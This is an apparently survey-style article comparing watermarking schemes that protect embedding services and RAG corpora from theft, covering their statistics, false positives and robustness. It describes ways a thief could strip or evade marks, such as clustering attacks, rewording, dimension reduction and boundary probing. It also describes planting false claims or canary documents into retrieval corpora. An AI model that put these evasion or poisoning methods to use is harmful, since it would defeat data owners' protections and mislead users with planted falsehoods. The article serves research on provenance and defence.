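*RegionMarker* marks a text when its vector falls in one of a set of chosen regions. To find a vector's region, the provider multiplies it by a secret matrix that reduces it to four numbers, then tests which side of each of four secret planes the result falls on. Each test gives a 1 or a 0, so there are 16 regions. The provider picks about a fifth of them and gives each its own target, the embedding of a secret text. It then moves each vector in a chosen region towards that region's target with a weight of 0.2.

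Suppose the four tests on "How long does the warranty last?" give 0.31, −0.12, 0.25 and −0.40. The signs put the question in region 1010. "How long is the pump guaranteed for?" might give 0.29, −0.15, 0.22 and −0.37, which have the same signs, so both questions get the same mark. Rewording can still remove the mark from a text near a region boundary, but swapping one word is no longer enough.

To test a suspect service, the provider sends it ordinary texts from each marked region and from unmarked ones, and compares how similar the two groups' embeddings are to the region's target. The provider also asks the service to embed the target text, as in the version of EmbMarker that withstands shifting. This also protects the mark from a thief who drops some of the dimensions before training the copy. In the tests, the thief kept only the first 1,024 of the 1,536 dimensions.

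The provider could detect the copy on all four datasets after CSE, rewording, shifting and this reduction. In the appendix of *RegionMarker*, the mark also survived when the thief shuffled all the positions or trained the copy further on unmarked data. The margins were sometimes thin. The paper reports the p-value only as "below 0.05" for SST2 after CSE and "below 0.02" for Enron Spam after the reduction. Like WARDEN, RegionMarker takes the smallest of several p-values, so its threshold needs the same correction. With three marked regions, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to about 0.017, and those two results might no longer count as detections.

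The use of several targets matters. When the researchers gave every region the same target, CSE hid the mark on SST2.

In *RegionMarker*'s retests of older schemes, ESpeW survived CSE on all four datasets, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues found the opposite, but they overwrote 50% of the positions in each marked vector, compared with 20% in *RegionMarker*. Overwriting more positions gives marked vectors more in common, which may have made the mark easier to remove with CSE.

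### A different mark for each meaning

SemMark, the scheme that Li and colleagues proposed in December 2025, also divides the space into regions, but it has no fixed targets. It uses six numbers and six planes, which makes 64 regions, and marks half of them. A small neural network M computes a separate mark for each vector e in those regions:

$$e'=\mathrm{Norm}\big((1-u)\,e+u\,M(e)\big)$$

The network is trained to give similar marks to texts with similar meanings, and to give each mark a similarity of about 0.5 to the vector it goes into. The weight u ranges from 0.25 to 0.30 and is highest for vectors with few close neighbours, where the researchers expect a change to disturb the overall arrangement of the embeddings less.

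To test ownership, the provider sends the suspect 500 ordinary texts from marked regions and 500 from unmarked ones. For each text, it computes the mark that M would give and checks how close the suspect's vector is to that mark. After CSE, the p-value was below 10⁻⁶ on MIND and below 10⁻¹⁰ on the other three datasets. Li and colleagues didn't test rewording.

The SemMark paper's version of the dimension-reduction attack uses principal components to shorten each purchased vector from 1,536 numbers to 1,024. The provider can't compare vectors of different lengths, so it fits a matrix that converts the copy's vectors back to 1,536 numbers. SemMark's p-values stayed below 10⁻¹⁰, but the fit may account for some of this, because it matches the copy's vectors to the provider's marked vectors and could itself add part of the mark. The difference in similarity was in fact larger after the attack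 than before it on all four datasets (5.6 points against 3.7 on SST2, for example). Running the same fit on an unmarked model would show how much of the signal the fit creates, but the paper's tests on unmarked models don't include this step.

SemMark's clearest advantage is that its test queries look ordinary. The screening classifier that caught at least 98% of the trigger-word queries flagged only 1 to 12% of SemMark's on three datasets. On Enron Spam it flagged 62%, probably because short spam emails resemble random words. The paper still counts Enron Spam as a success, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but the average difference in similarity was only 0.13 points. The difference was negative with 100 to 300 test texts per set, so texts from marked regions were further from their marks than other texts were. The statistical test detects any difference between the two sets, even one in the wrong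 direction, so this result is weak evidence of copying.

### When an innocent model looks guilty

Marking by region can cause the same kind of false positive as WARDEN's secret vectors, because texts in one region tend to have related meanings. If a target is the embedding of a sentence about refunds, questions about warranties will be fairly close to it even without a watermark.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by replacing their network with one fixed vector. The test then gave p-values below 0.01 for unmarked models on all four datasets. With the network, those p-values were above 0.17.

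Chen and colleagues found the same problem in RegionMarker. They ran its ownership test on copies of an unmarked model, and it wrongly indicated theft on Enron Spam, AG News and MIND, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ on the last two. On SST2 the average p-value was above 0.17, but some runs fell below 0.05. The main experiments in *RegionMarker* include no unmarked model, so they can't rule out such false positives. Chen and colleagues found no official code and rebuilt the scheme from its description. They were also promoting a competing scheme, so the exact figures may not hold for the original. But SemMark's fixed-vector test supports the explanation.

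GeoMark uses one target and marks areas far from it. The provider takes a real embedding as the target, then picks five anchors one at a time, each time choosing the embedding that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among the target and the earlier anchors. The provider marks the 4% of vectors closest to each anchor, about 20% in all, by adding 0.4 times the target to each vector and scaling the result to length 1.

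In unmarked models, texts near the anchors were on average further from the target than other texts on three of the four datasets. GeoMark's test counts only a difference in the other direction, so this bias makes it less likely to flag an unmarked model by mistake. The p-values for unmarked models ranged from about 0.4 to above 0.99. When Chen and colleagues picked the anchors at random, some runs gave p-values below 0.05.

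CSE could easily remove EmbMarker's watermark because the marked vectors all shared a single target. Chen and colleagues argue that GeoMark resists CSE because its marked vectors come from five distant areas and have less in common. In their tests, the mark survived CSE, rewording, shifting and truncation to 1,024 numbers on all four datasets.

### Naming the customer who leaked

The schemes above can show that a copy came from the provider's model, but not which customer's purchases went into it. *RShield* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) hides a customer's identity in the vectors as a sequence of symbols. Training a copy garbles some of the symbols, so RShield uses Reed–Solomon error correction, which adds enough redundancy to repair a few mistakes.

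A small example shows the principle. To send the numbers 3 and 2, treat them as the line y = 3 + 2x and send its heights at x = 0 to 5, which are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Suppose two of them arrive wrong, as 3, 5, 8, 9, 1 and 13. The original line still passes through four of the six points. Any other line crosses it at most once, so it can match at most one correct point and the two wrong ones. The receiver therefore looks for the line that fits the most points. In general, a message of k symbols sent as n symbols can survive

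$$\left\lfloor\frac{n-k}{2}\right\rfloor\ \text{errors}$$

RShield adds four symbols to each message, so it can correct two errors. There are 257 possible symbols, each with its own secret vector at right angles to all the others. Each position in the message has its own pair of rare trigger words. When a text contains a trigger for a position, a small neural network moves the text's vector towards the secret vector for the symbol at that position. To read the message from a suspect service, the provider sends it texts containing each position's triggers. Each returned vector counts as a vote for the closest secret vector, and the majority decides the symbol at that position.

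Xiang and colleagues recovered the full message from every marked copy on all four datasets and from none of the unmarked models. They needed the error correction because only 90% of the symbols were correct on AG News and 92% on Enron Spam. The mark reduced classifier accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On SST2 they could still recover a 144-bit message, but the marked vectors formed visible clusters, so they recommend using at most 128 bits.

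The p-values in this paper are useless as evidence because they were below 10⁻¹⁴³ for marked copies but also below 10⁻¹¹³ for unmarked models. The difference in similarity is much more informative, at about 100 points for marked copies and less than 2 for unmarked models.

RShield doesn't tie its mark to meaning, and it may be easier to remove than the older trigger-word schemes. A difference of 100 points means that the copy returns something very close to the secret vector for trigger texts. If the purchased vectors are similarly close to it, they would hardly move when a thief adds a sentence to the text, and the semantic perturbation attack detects this lack of movement. The secret vectors are fixed lists of numbers rather than embeddings of secret texts, so shifting the positions would probably scramble the message. Xiang and colleagues report no tests of CSE, rewording or reduced dimensions.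 They acknowledge that resisting attacks on meaning is an open problem, and that customers who pool their purchases could confuse the trace. Anyone who obtained the secret vectors could also forge another customer's identity.

### Attacks still to come

The table compares the newer schemes on SST2, Enron Spam and MIND. Each figure is the upper bound that the designers reported for their scheme's weakest result on those datasets, so a smaller figure is better for the provider.

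| Scheme | CSE | Rewording | Fewer dimensions | Shifted positions | Semantic perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegionMarker | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| SemMark | 10⁻⁶ | Not tested | 10⁻¹⁰ | Not tested | Not tested |
| GeoMark | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Not tested |
| RShield | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues' check of RegionMarker for false positives is the only outside test in these papers. Only the designers have tried to remove any of the four marks. *RegionMarker* calls its scheme robust against "all existing attacks", although the semantic perturbation attack had appeared a year earlier.

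That attack would probably do badly against region-based marks in its present form. An unrelated sentence would often push a text out of its marked region, so the mark would disappear instead of holding the vector in place. But a thief could reverse the method and change a text in small steps, looking for a sudden jump as it crosses a boundary. With GeoMark, if the target is at right angles to the text's vector, crossing the boundary changes the vector to one with a similarity of only

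$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2}}\approx 0.93$$

A free embedding model would show no such jump, so the thief could look for the mark by comparing the two. SemMark's marks might be harder to spot this way because they vary from text to text, but they start abruptly at a boundary. Tying the mark to meaning seems to help against rewording, but its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown.

### What a mark in the vectors proves about a corpus

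Suppose the pump manufacturer buys marked embeddings for its documents and stores them in its RAG system. A thief who copies the whole database gets the marked vectors along with the text. If the thief trains an embedding model on those vectors and sells access to it, the embedding provider can detect the mark. With RShield, the provider could also read the customer's identity, but that customer is the manufacturer, which is the victim.

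Suppose the thief copies only the text and runs it through a free embedding model, the same step that gets around a signature on the vectors. The warranty terms still contain any trigger words and still mean the same thing, but the free model wasn't trained to add a mark in response to either. The new vectors therefore have no mark, even if the thief never knew the old ones had one. If the free model is good enough, the thief's RAG system can answer warranty questions as well as before.

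The manufacturer would have trouble testing for the mark even if the thief kept the old vectors, because all of these tests need the vectors and a RAG system returns written answers instead. If a court ordered the thief to hand over the vectors, the mark would show that they came from the provider's model, but so do the vectors of every honest customer.

Lv and colleagues similarly argue against putting the watermark in the retriever's model, because a thief can replace that model with an unmarked one and keep the documents. They also reject watermarks designed for ordinary databases, because checking them requires direct access to the stored data. They conclude that the mark has to be in the documents and still show in the answer after the thief's language model has rewritten the text.

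## Can a statistical pattern in the wording show that a corpus was used?

An owner can put the mark in the documents' content or in their wording. A mark in the wording slightly favors some words over others, so the owner doesn't have to plant false facts. Copyright research on RAG usually aims to prove that a corpus was used. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 73% of the papers on copyright or ownership mainly measure whether an auditor can detect the use of a corpus, and none mainly measures whether the system's answers copy protected text.

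### Red and green words

The method comes from efforts to recognise machine-written text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed it for companies that want to identify the output of their own models. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token accordingly. The watermark changes the scores just before each pick:

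1. Combine a secret key with the preceding token, and use the result to start a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to put a fixed share γ of the vocabulary on a green list. The other tokens are red.
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token, then pick as usual.

If the green tokens had a total probability of g before the change, they now have

$$g'=\frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta}+1-g}$$

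With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3.5, the watermark raises g from about 0.25 to 0.92 where many tokens would fit equally well. But after "Barack" the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red, the combined probability of the green tokens rises only from 0.1% to about 3%, and the model will almost certainly still write "Obama". The watermark is therefore weaker where there are fewer ways to word something, as in much program code.

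To check a text, the key holder recreates the green lists and counts. This takes the key but not the model that wrote the text. If G of the text's T tokens are green, the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a text of 36 tokens had 28 green ones, when nine would be expected by chance. This gives a z-score above 7. Unmarked text should exceed a z-score of 4 only about 3 times in 100,000.

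### Pooling the answers

Ward, a scheme by Jovanović and colleagues, carries this mark through a RAG system. The owner has a watermarked language model rewrite each document, then publishes the rewrite. To test a suspect system, the owner asks it an ordinary, open-ended question about each document. If the retriever returns the marked version, the generator reuses some of its phrases, and the answer contains slightly more green tokens than expected by chance.

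Ward computes each green list from a window of only two tokens, so short phrases can keep their green tokens when the generator copies them. With a window of four, accuracy fell from 100% to 80% on the harder of two test corpora. A short window can normally let someone with unlimited queries to a watermarked model work out its green lists, but the owner of a corpus doesn't offer anyone such a model.

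One answer is rarely enough. By chance, an answer of 400 tokens has 100 green ones when γ = 0.25, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A z-score of 4 would take 135, or 34%, and the generator's own wording dilutes the mark too much for that. Ward therefore joins all the answers into one long text. The green share needed for a given z-score is

$$\gamma+z\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{T}}$$

For 100 answers of 400 tokens, T is 40,000 and the square root is 0.00217. The required share is 0.25 + 4 × 0.00217, or about 25.9%. The owner needs 10,347 green tokens, compared with the 10,000 expected by chance.

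### Repeated phrases and leaked wording

A surplus this small can also easily arise by accident. The same sequence of tokens always gets the same colours, so a repeated phrase adds to the count without adding evidence. Suppose a company's name ends in a green token, and a system that never used the corpus writes the name five times in each of 100 answers. All 500 of those tokens are green, compared with the 125 expected by chance, and the surplus of 375 is enough to push the z-score to 4.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each sequence only the first time it appears, and Ward does this across the whole pool of answers.

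The owner's questions can also introduce the mark into the answers. Suppose the original warranty terms read "The warranty lasts two years" and the marked version reads "Coverage extends for two years". If the owner asks how long coverage extends, a system that has never seen the marked version may well start its answer with "Coverage extends". Jovanović and colleagues found that false positives increased drastically when questions were based on marked text or carried a watermark themselves. An owner should keep the original documents and generate the questions from them with a model that doesn't watermark its output.

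### Several articles about the same story

Jovanović and colleagues call the owner's task RAG dataset inference. Older methods, known as membership inference, test whether a single document is in the corpus. They often check whether the system can supply the document's facts, but this fails when other sources contain the same facts. If two newspapers report a pump recall, a system licensed to use only one of them can still answer questions about the other's article.

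To test this case, the researchers built a dataset called FARAD from RepLiQA, a collection of articles about invented people and events that no language model could have seen in training. GPT-4o reduced each article to five key facts and ten minor ones. Four language models then each wrote a new article containing all five key facts and two of the minor ones. They could also add invented quotes or opinions. FARAD has 3,591 groups of four such articles.

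The experiments used two corpora. The easy one had 800 articles, each about a different story. The hard one had 3,000 articles, three for each of 1,000 stories. In both tests, the owner had 200 articles. When the hard test was run on systems that hadn't used the owner's articles, those articles were a fourth model's versions of stories already in the corpus, so the corpus contained most of the same facts but none of the owner's text.

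Ward was compared with two adapted membership tests and a simple new one. One adapted test gives the system the start of a document and measures how closely the reply resembles the rest. The other asks the system whether the document is among the retrieved passages. The new test uses a question meant to be answerable only from that document and counts any answer as a sign of use. It made no mistakes on the easy corpus, but on the hard corpus, with a real retriever and a defensive prompt, it flagged every system that had not used the documents. The two adapted tests flagged none of those systems, but on the easy corpus the defensive prompt made them miss many systems that had used the documents.

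### How Ward performed

The researchers tested Ward with three generators, two system prompts and five random seeds. One prompt gave plain instructions for answering questions. The other told the generator never to repeat text verbatim, to answer in its own words, and to refuse questions about its sources. Across both corpora, this made 60 tests on systems that used the marked articles and 60 on systems that did not. Ward classified all 120 correctly.

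The table gives the lowest z-score from the five runs on systems that used the marked articles. The z-scores were converted from the published p-values, and the threshold was 4.

| Generator | Easy, plain prompt | Easy, defensive prompt | Hard, plain prompt | Hard, defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.0 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 38 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 6.7 |

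Overlapping articles weakened the mark a lot, because the generator mixed phrases from the marked article with phrases from two unmarked ones about the same story. The defensive prompt weakened it further. With GPT-3.5, the two together left a fairly small margin even after 200 questions. All three generators are from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model might be better at following an instruction to use its own words.

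These tests assumed that the generator always received the marked article if the corpus contained it. When Jovanović and colleagues used a real retriever with Llama 3.1 70B, the retrieval rate was 93.6%, which was high enough for Ward to reach full accuracy with 40 questions on the easy corpus and 80 on the hard one.

They also tried a stricter defence that stops the generator from writing any run of ten tokens that appears in the retrieved documents. Ward still reached full accuracy on the hard corpus after 60 questions. The generator could still copy up to nine tokens at a time, which is long enough to carry a watermark based on two-token windows. They did not test paraphrasing or translation of whole documents or answers.

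### When only part of the corpus is used

A thief may take only some of the marked documents. The owner doesn't know which ones, so questions about the missing documents add answers with no surplus of green tokens. If a share ω of the documents is missing, the z-score falls to roughly

$$z_{\text{part}}\approx(1-\omega)\,z_{\text{full}}$$

For Llama 3.1 70B on the hard corpus with the plain prompt, the full z-score was at least 20.8. With 80% of the documents missing, the formula gives about 4.2, just above the threshold. In the partial-use experiment, Ward could still detect this system when it had only 20% of the documents.

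GPT-3.5 with the defensive prompt had a smaller margin above the threshold of 4. Its z-scores were between 6 and 7 with all the documents present, so losing a fifth of them should lower the scores to between 4.8 and 5.6, close enough to the threshold for some runs to fall below it by chance. Ward made its first errors in this setting when 20% of the documents were missing.

These errors were false negatives, although Jovanović and colleagues call them false positives. The systems in this experiment did use the owner's documents, and the p-values rose as more documents were missing. The experiment gives no reason to think that partial use leads to false accusations.

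### One key for every test

The stated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is an average over all possible keys, but an owner chooses one key before publishing and can't change it later. The rate for that key can be much higher than the average, as Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Suppose 90% of keys never flag innocent text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but an owner with one of the bad keys will flag one innocent text in ten. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on each of several text and image watermarks, including the red-green one, and virtually all the schemes had keys with rates well above the advertised 1%.

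They recommend a much stricter threshold, for a reason that takes only a line of algebra. If the average false positive rate at threshold t is no more than t, the share of keys with a rate above a can't exceed

$$\frac{t}{a}$$

since otherwise those keys alone would pull the average above t. At Ward's threshold of 0.00003, at most 0.3% of keys can have a false positive rate above 1%. At a threshold of 0.01, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. The argument needs the average itself to be right, and for red-green marks this is only approximately true, because it treats the green lists for different windows as independent.

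Ward's tests on innocent systems are too few to confirm such a low rate. No errors in 60 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The lowest of the 60 p-values was 0.0014, well above the threshold. However, at least four were below 0.012, when chance would produce fewer than one on average. The runs shared some texts, so this excess may mean little. An owner could check a key before using it by running the test on many systems known to be innocent.

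### Marked documents about invented things

Rewriting is a poor option when the exact wording matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, who are not the authors of the survey, leave the owner's documents alone and add a few new ones, called canaries. For each canary, they do the following:

1. Pick a document from the corpus at random, and have a language model note its topic, subtopic, style and length.
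2. Have the model invent some entities that suit the subtopic, and describe them and how they are related.
3. Have a watermarked model turn the descriptions into an article.
4. Have an unmarked model write a question that only this article can answer.

One of their canaries describes a study of diet and heart disease by the "Flavonoid Research Institute" and the "NutriQuest Study Group", neither of which exists. Kwok and colleagues' sentinels also describe invented things, but the owner tests them by checking whether the system can supply the invented fact. With the canaries, the owner pools the answers and counts green tokens, as in Ward. Kwok and colleagues mistakenly say that the canary scheme rewrites the corpus.

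Liu and colleagues added canaries to NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, and put the result into a corpus of about 8 million web pages. With Contriever-ms and k = 3, the retriever found the right canary for all 500 test questions, though retrieval is easier when no other document mentions the same entities. They also compared the scheme with Ward on NFCorpus and on a collection of forum posts about the Mathematica software. The table shows the share of systems using the protected documents that each scheme detected when its threshold allowed 1% false positives.

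| Questions asked | Medical: Ward | Medical: canaries | Software: Ward | Software: canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 29.4% | 2.4% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 85.0% | 1.6% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 52.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 79.2% | 100% | 4.1% | 100% |

Ward did little better than guessing on the software posts, where code and commands leave few words that can be changed. The canaries avoid this problem because the owner can write them as ordinary prose. Full detection was still possible when the system prompt strictly banned verbatim text, though it took 14 questions instead of 12.

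The canaries' designers made this comparison with 12 questions, well short of the 80 to 100 that Ward needed for full accuracy in some of its own designers' tests. The threshold is also much looser than Ward's. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z-score of about 2.3 under the usual formula. Reaching Ward's threshold of 4 with the same proportional surplus of green tokens would take about three times as much text.

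### A green list that never changes

Liu and colleagues use a variant of the watermark with a single green list containing half of the vocabulary. A green word stays green whatever comes before it, so the watermark can survive even when the generator reorders a sentence. But the choice of list strongly affects false positives, because a few common words make up much of any English text.

Suppose "the" is green and accounts for 6% of the tokens in the answers of a system that did not use the corpus, while the other tokens are green half the time. The green share is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5, or 53%. Twelve answers of 400 tokens each would contain 2,544 green tokens, compared with the 2,400 expected under the formula, giving a z-score of 4.2. Counting each distinct word only once would reduce this problem, but Liu and colleagues' formula counts every token.

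Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting results at a measured false positive rate rather than relying on the formula. But a threshold measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Dao and colleagues found this with SynthID-Text, a different watermark that Google uses for Gemini and Anthropic for Claude. After they set its threshold using sample texts, the detector's false positive rate on Python code was too high for every key they tried.

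The canary questions may cause false positives too. The model that writes them reads the marked article, a practice Jovanović and colleagues warn against. The question about the invented institutes uses the words "collaboration" and "cardiovascular health", which also appear in the canary, so an innocent system could repeat them in its answer. A fair threshold would have to be based on innocent systems' answers to these same questions, and Liu and colleagues don't describe how they obtained theirs.

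### Cost and dilution

Testing is cheap with either scheme. Jovanović and colleagues estimate that asking 100 questions of a system running GPT-3.5 costs $0.63 at late-2024 prices, and less than $2 with the other commercial models they considered. Ward's main cost is rewriting the documents, but owners can reduce it by marking only the documents they plan to ask about.

Rewriting can also damage the documents. A language model rated Ward's versions almost as highly as the originals (0.898 against 0.903), but a quality score can miss serious changes. In the example Jovanović and colleagues print, the rewriting model replaced an entrepreneur's quoted words with a different and longer quotation, which a newspaper couldn't publish. Liu and colleagues ran Ward on classical Chinese poems and had a system answer questions about them. The share of good answers fell from 91% to 72%, while adding canaries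 made no difference.

Canaries have a different drawback because they put false statements in the corpus. One canary recommends an invented supplement for weight loss and cites clinical studies that never took place. A doctor who searches the corpus for advice on weight-loss drugs could retrieve it. Liu and colleagues measured answer quality on the poems and on reading questions that involve arithmetic, so their results don't show how much harm canaries would do in a medical corpus.

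Neither scheme depends much on the total size of the thief's corpus, as long as the retriever still finds the marked document. Taking only part of the owner's corpus is a bigger problem for canaries, because there are so few of them. If a thief takes a random fifth of a corpus with 12 canaries, the chance of taking none is

$$0.8^{12}\approx 0.07$$

and on average only two or three will be in the stolen part. With Ward, the same theft from 200 marked documents would include about 40.

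Asking several questions about each document can make up for having few marked documents. At a 1% false positive rate, again, Liu and colleagues detected 96.6% of the systems that used the corpus with a single canary and 14 different questions, and all of them with five canaries. An owner who doesn't know which canaries the thief took would have to test each one separately and correct for the number of tests. Ward also works well with four questions per document, so an owner can use 25 documents instead of 100. With more questions per document, the answers start to repeat the same marked phrases, and the test ignores the repeats. At 50 questions per document, each question yielded about half as many usable tokens.

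*Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines the two kinds of mark. The owner adds invented knowledge to each document, then has a language model regenerate the document with a preference for green tokens. The paper's test collection resembles FARAD and contains four versions of each of 3,000 RepLiQA articles. If the generator leaves out the invented knowledge, the owner can still look for the green-token pattern, but has to accept both altered wording and false content in the documents.

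A thief who can recognise canaries can delete a dozen documents and keep everything else. Liu and colleagues found that their canaries read about as naturally as the original documents, with an average perplexity of 6.95 compared with 6.74, so a filter for odd text would probably miss them. Ward's documents had a higher perplexity, at 9.45, but a thief who deleted them would lose the stolen text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fact-checker might notice that a canary's entities don't exist. They suggest writing canaries about real entities instead, which would be harder to spot but also harder to retrieve.

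## Can planted content show use without corrupting the corpus?

The canaries' invented subjects help the retriever find them, but the evidence of use is still in their wording. With the sentinels, the evidence is the planted claim itself. This works only if a system that hasn't used the corpus is unlikely to produce the same claim, which rules out most true statements. But an owner who plants false statements risks misleading honest users.

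### Why a claim survives rewriting

Suppose a planted passage says that the pump manufacturer's seal kit requires a copper washer. A thief's paraphrasing tool might turn this into "You can't fit the seal kit without a washer made of copper."

If each green list depends on the two tokens before it, a token is sure to keep its colour only when it and those two tokens all survive unchanged. If rewriting keeps each token with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, this happens for

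$$0.6^3\approx 0.22$$

of the tokens. The rest are green only about as often as in unmarked text. The claim about the copper washer survives because a paraphrase without it would no longer mean the same thing. A thief wants the corpus for its facts, so any rewriting that keeps the corpus valuable should keep the planted claims too. When Kwok and colleagues paraphrased retrieved passages, marks based on claims remained detectable and marks based on wording did not.

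### False claims chosen with a secret key

RAG-WM, the scheme by Lv and colleagues, builds its claims from things the corpus already mentions. A language model reads a random sample of documents and lists the entities in them (such as people, places and products) and the relations between them. The owner keeps the most frequent ones, since rare ones might stand out. A hash function that takes a secret key then picks a chain of entities and the relations that will connect them:

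$$\text{next entity}=H(\text{key},e_i)\bmod |E|,\qquad \text{relation}=H(\text{key},e_i,e_j)\bmod |R|$$

Here H is the hash function, e with a subscript is an entity, |E| and |R| are the lengths of the entity and relation lists, and "mod" means the remainder after division. Suppose the manufacturer's list has eight entities and the hash is 43. The remainder is 3, so the owner uses entity number 3, say the seal kit. If the next hash gives the Leeds office and the relation hash gives "requires", the planted claim is that the seal kit requires the Leeds office.

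The owner uses three components to turn each claim into text. A generator writes several short texts that state the claim. A local RAG system, standing in for the thief's, retrieves them and answers a question such as "How are the seal kit and the Leeds office related?" A discriminator then checks whether the answer contains the relation. If it doesn't, the generator tries again, up to a set number of attempts. PoisonedRAG's attacker tests false accounts in much the same way before planting them.

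The owner then attaches each text to an existing passage. When Lv and colleagues instead added the texts to MS MARCO as separate documents, the retriever found the mark for only 47% of test questions, and the number of matches in 30 questions fell from 18–23 to 7 or 8. On the much smaller NFCorpus, the retriever still found the mark for 93% of questions. Attaching the texts is therefore most useful in a large corpus, but it puts a false sentence inside a genuine document.

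### What RAG-WM detected and what it disturbed

To simulate a theft, Lv and colleagues gave the marked corpora to four generators from 2023 or earlier (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) and asked each system 30 questions. They also compared Llama 2's answers to ordinary questions with and without the marks in the corpus.

| Corpus | Marked texts as a share of the corpus | Matches in 30 test questions | Ordinary questions with the same answer | Ordinary questions with the same retrieved text |
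|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.14% | 17–20 | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| NFCorpus | 6.8% | 20–26 | 96.9% | 89.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.007% | 18–24 | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| HotpotQA | 0.004% | 19–27 | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| MS MARCO | 0.003% | 18–23 | 97.1% | 98.7% |

All these counts are far above the three matches that Lv and colleagues require. Kwok and colleagues assume a 30% chance-match rate for the same marks, and even at that rate the lowest count, 17, gives a p-value of about 0.002. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer contained the planted relation, and human judges' counts differed from its counts by at most three matches. The marks also remained detectable in two more elaborate designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, with 19 to 26 matches.

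After the marks were added, an average of 97.9% of ordinary questions got the same answer and 95.2% retrieved the same text. On Natural Questions, only 184 marked texts in a corpus of about 2.7 million changed what the retriever returned for 5% of questions. Lv and colleagues explain that marks interfere when ordinary questions mention the same entities, and RAG-WM deliberately uses frequent ones. Their tests also retrieved only one passage per question by default, and a system that retrieves five gives the marks more chances to appear.

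### The objection to real names

The hash picks entities without regard to meaning, so many of the claims are absurd. Kwok and colleagues rebuilt the scheme and got claims that vitamin D requires Harbin (a Chinese city) and that poverty requires a $300,000 house. *Knowledge-Infused Multi-Bit Watermarking for RAG Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) quotes another claim, that Spain contains serum LDL (a form of cholesterol).

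Kwok and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate RAG-WM's planted texts and their own. It rated 85% of RAG-WM's texts implausible, compared with 11% of theirs. It also flagged false advice that someone might act on in 14% of RAG-WM's texts and 6% of theirs. The second comparison matters more for safety, because a false claim that aspirin treats malaria would be easier to believe, and much more dangerous, than a claim that a vitamin requires a city.

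They also measured a system's accuracy on two sets of questions that require more than looking up a fact. MultiHop-RAG questions need evidence from several passages, and DROP questions involve operations such as counting or arithmetic.

| Question set | No marks | SentinelRAG | RAG-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop-RAG | 49.4% | 49.0% | 46.8% |
| DROP | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.0% |

RAG-WM's relative losses are 5.3% and 8.5%, compared with 0.8% and zero for SentinelRAG. RAG-WM's absolute losses are 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Lv and colleagues found that about 2.1% of answers changed, so the two teams' results are closer than they appear from the relative losses. Lv and colleagues describe their result as good fidelity, whereas Kwok and colleagues, who are promoting a rival scheme, treat theirs as significant damage.

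### Claims about things that do not exist

SentinelRAG avoids most of this interference by inventing the entities as well as the claims. A language model first extracts facts from a sample of the corpus as subject, relation and object. From these, a second model works out what facts in the field usually look like, such as which properties a drug or a computer chip has, and invents new ones on the same pattern. The owner selects and writes up 50 of them as described earlier for Xylophine-9. Another sentinel describes the "Cognate-Array Processor 7", a chip made on the "CFET-38 silicon carbide platform". An ordinary user has no reason to ask about either.

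Some of the published examples are less isolated from real topics. One test question asks which material "spin wave superposition" is used in, and spin waves are a real subject in physics. Another asks what improved synaptic plasticity compared with untreated controls. The expected answer is the invented "therapeutic agent Q", but the question doesn't name it, and real studies report improvements of this kind. A researcher searching for treatments could retrieve the fictional trial.

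Kwok and colleagues attribute such cases to imperfect generation and suggest adding a filter that rejects and regenerates risky sentinels. They acknowledge that their current version doesn't check whether an invented name already belongs to something real. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize the canary scheme, which can produce statements such as "Terminus, a planet in the solar system". Although Terminus is invented, the statement is still a false claim about the real solar system.

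Inventing an entity is harder when the corpus contains procedures or code, so Kwok and colleagues instead plant warnings in how-to articles and made-up parameters or deprecation notices in software. The marks were detectable and caused almost no interference in the tests, but a programmer who found a false deprecation notice might rewrite working code.

### A test with 50 questions

To test a suspect system, the owner asks one question about each of the 50 sentinels. Kwok and colleagues assume that an innocent system has a 2% chance of matching each one, so it would average one accidental match. The table shows the probability and p-value for each number of matches.

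| Matches | Probability of exactly this many | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 37.2% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.078 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.0032 |

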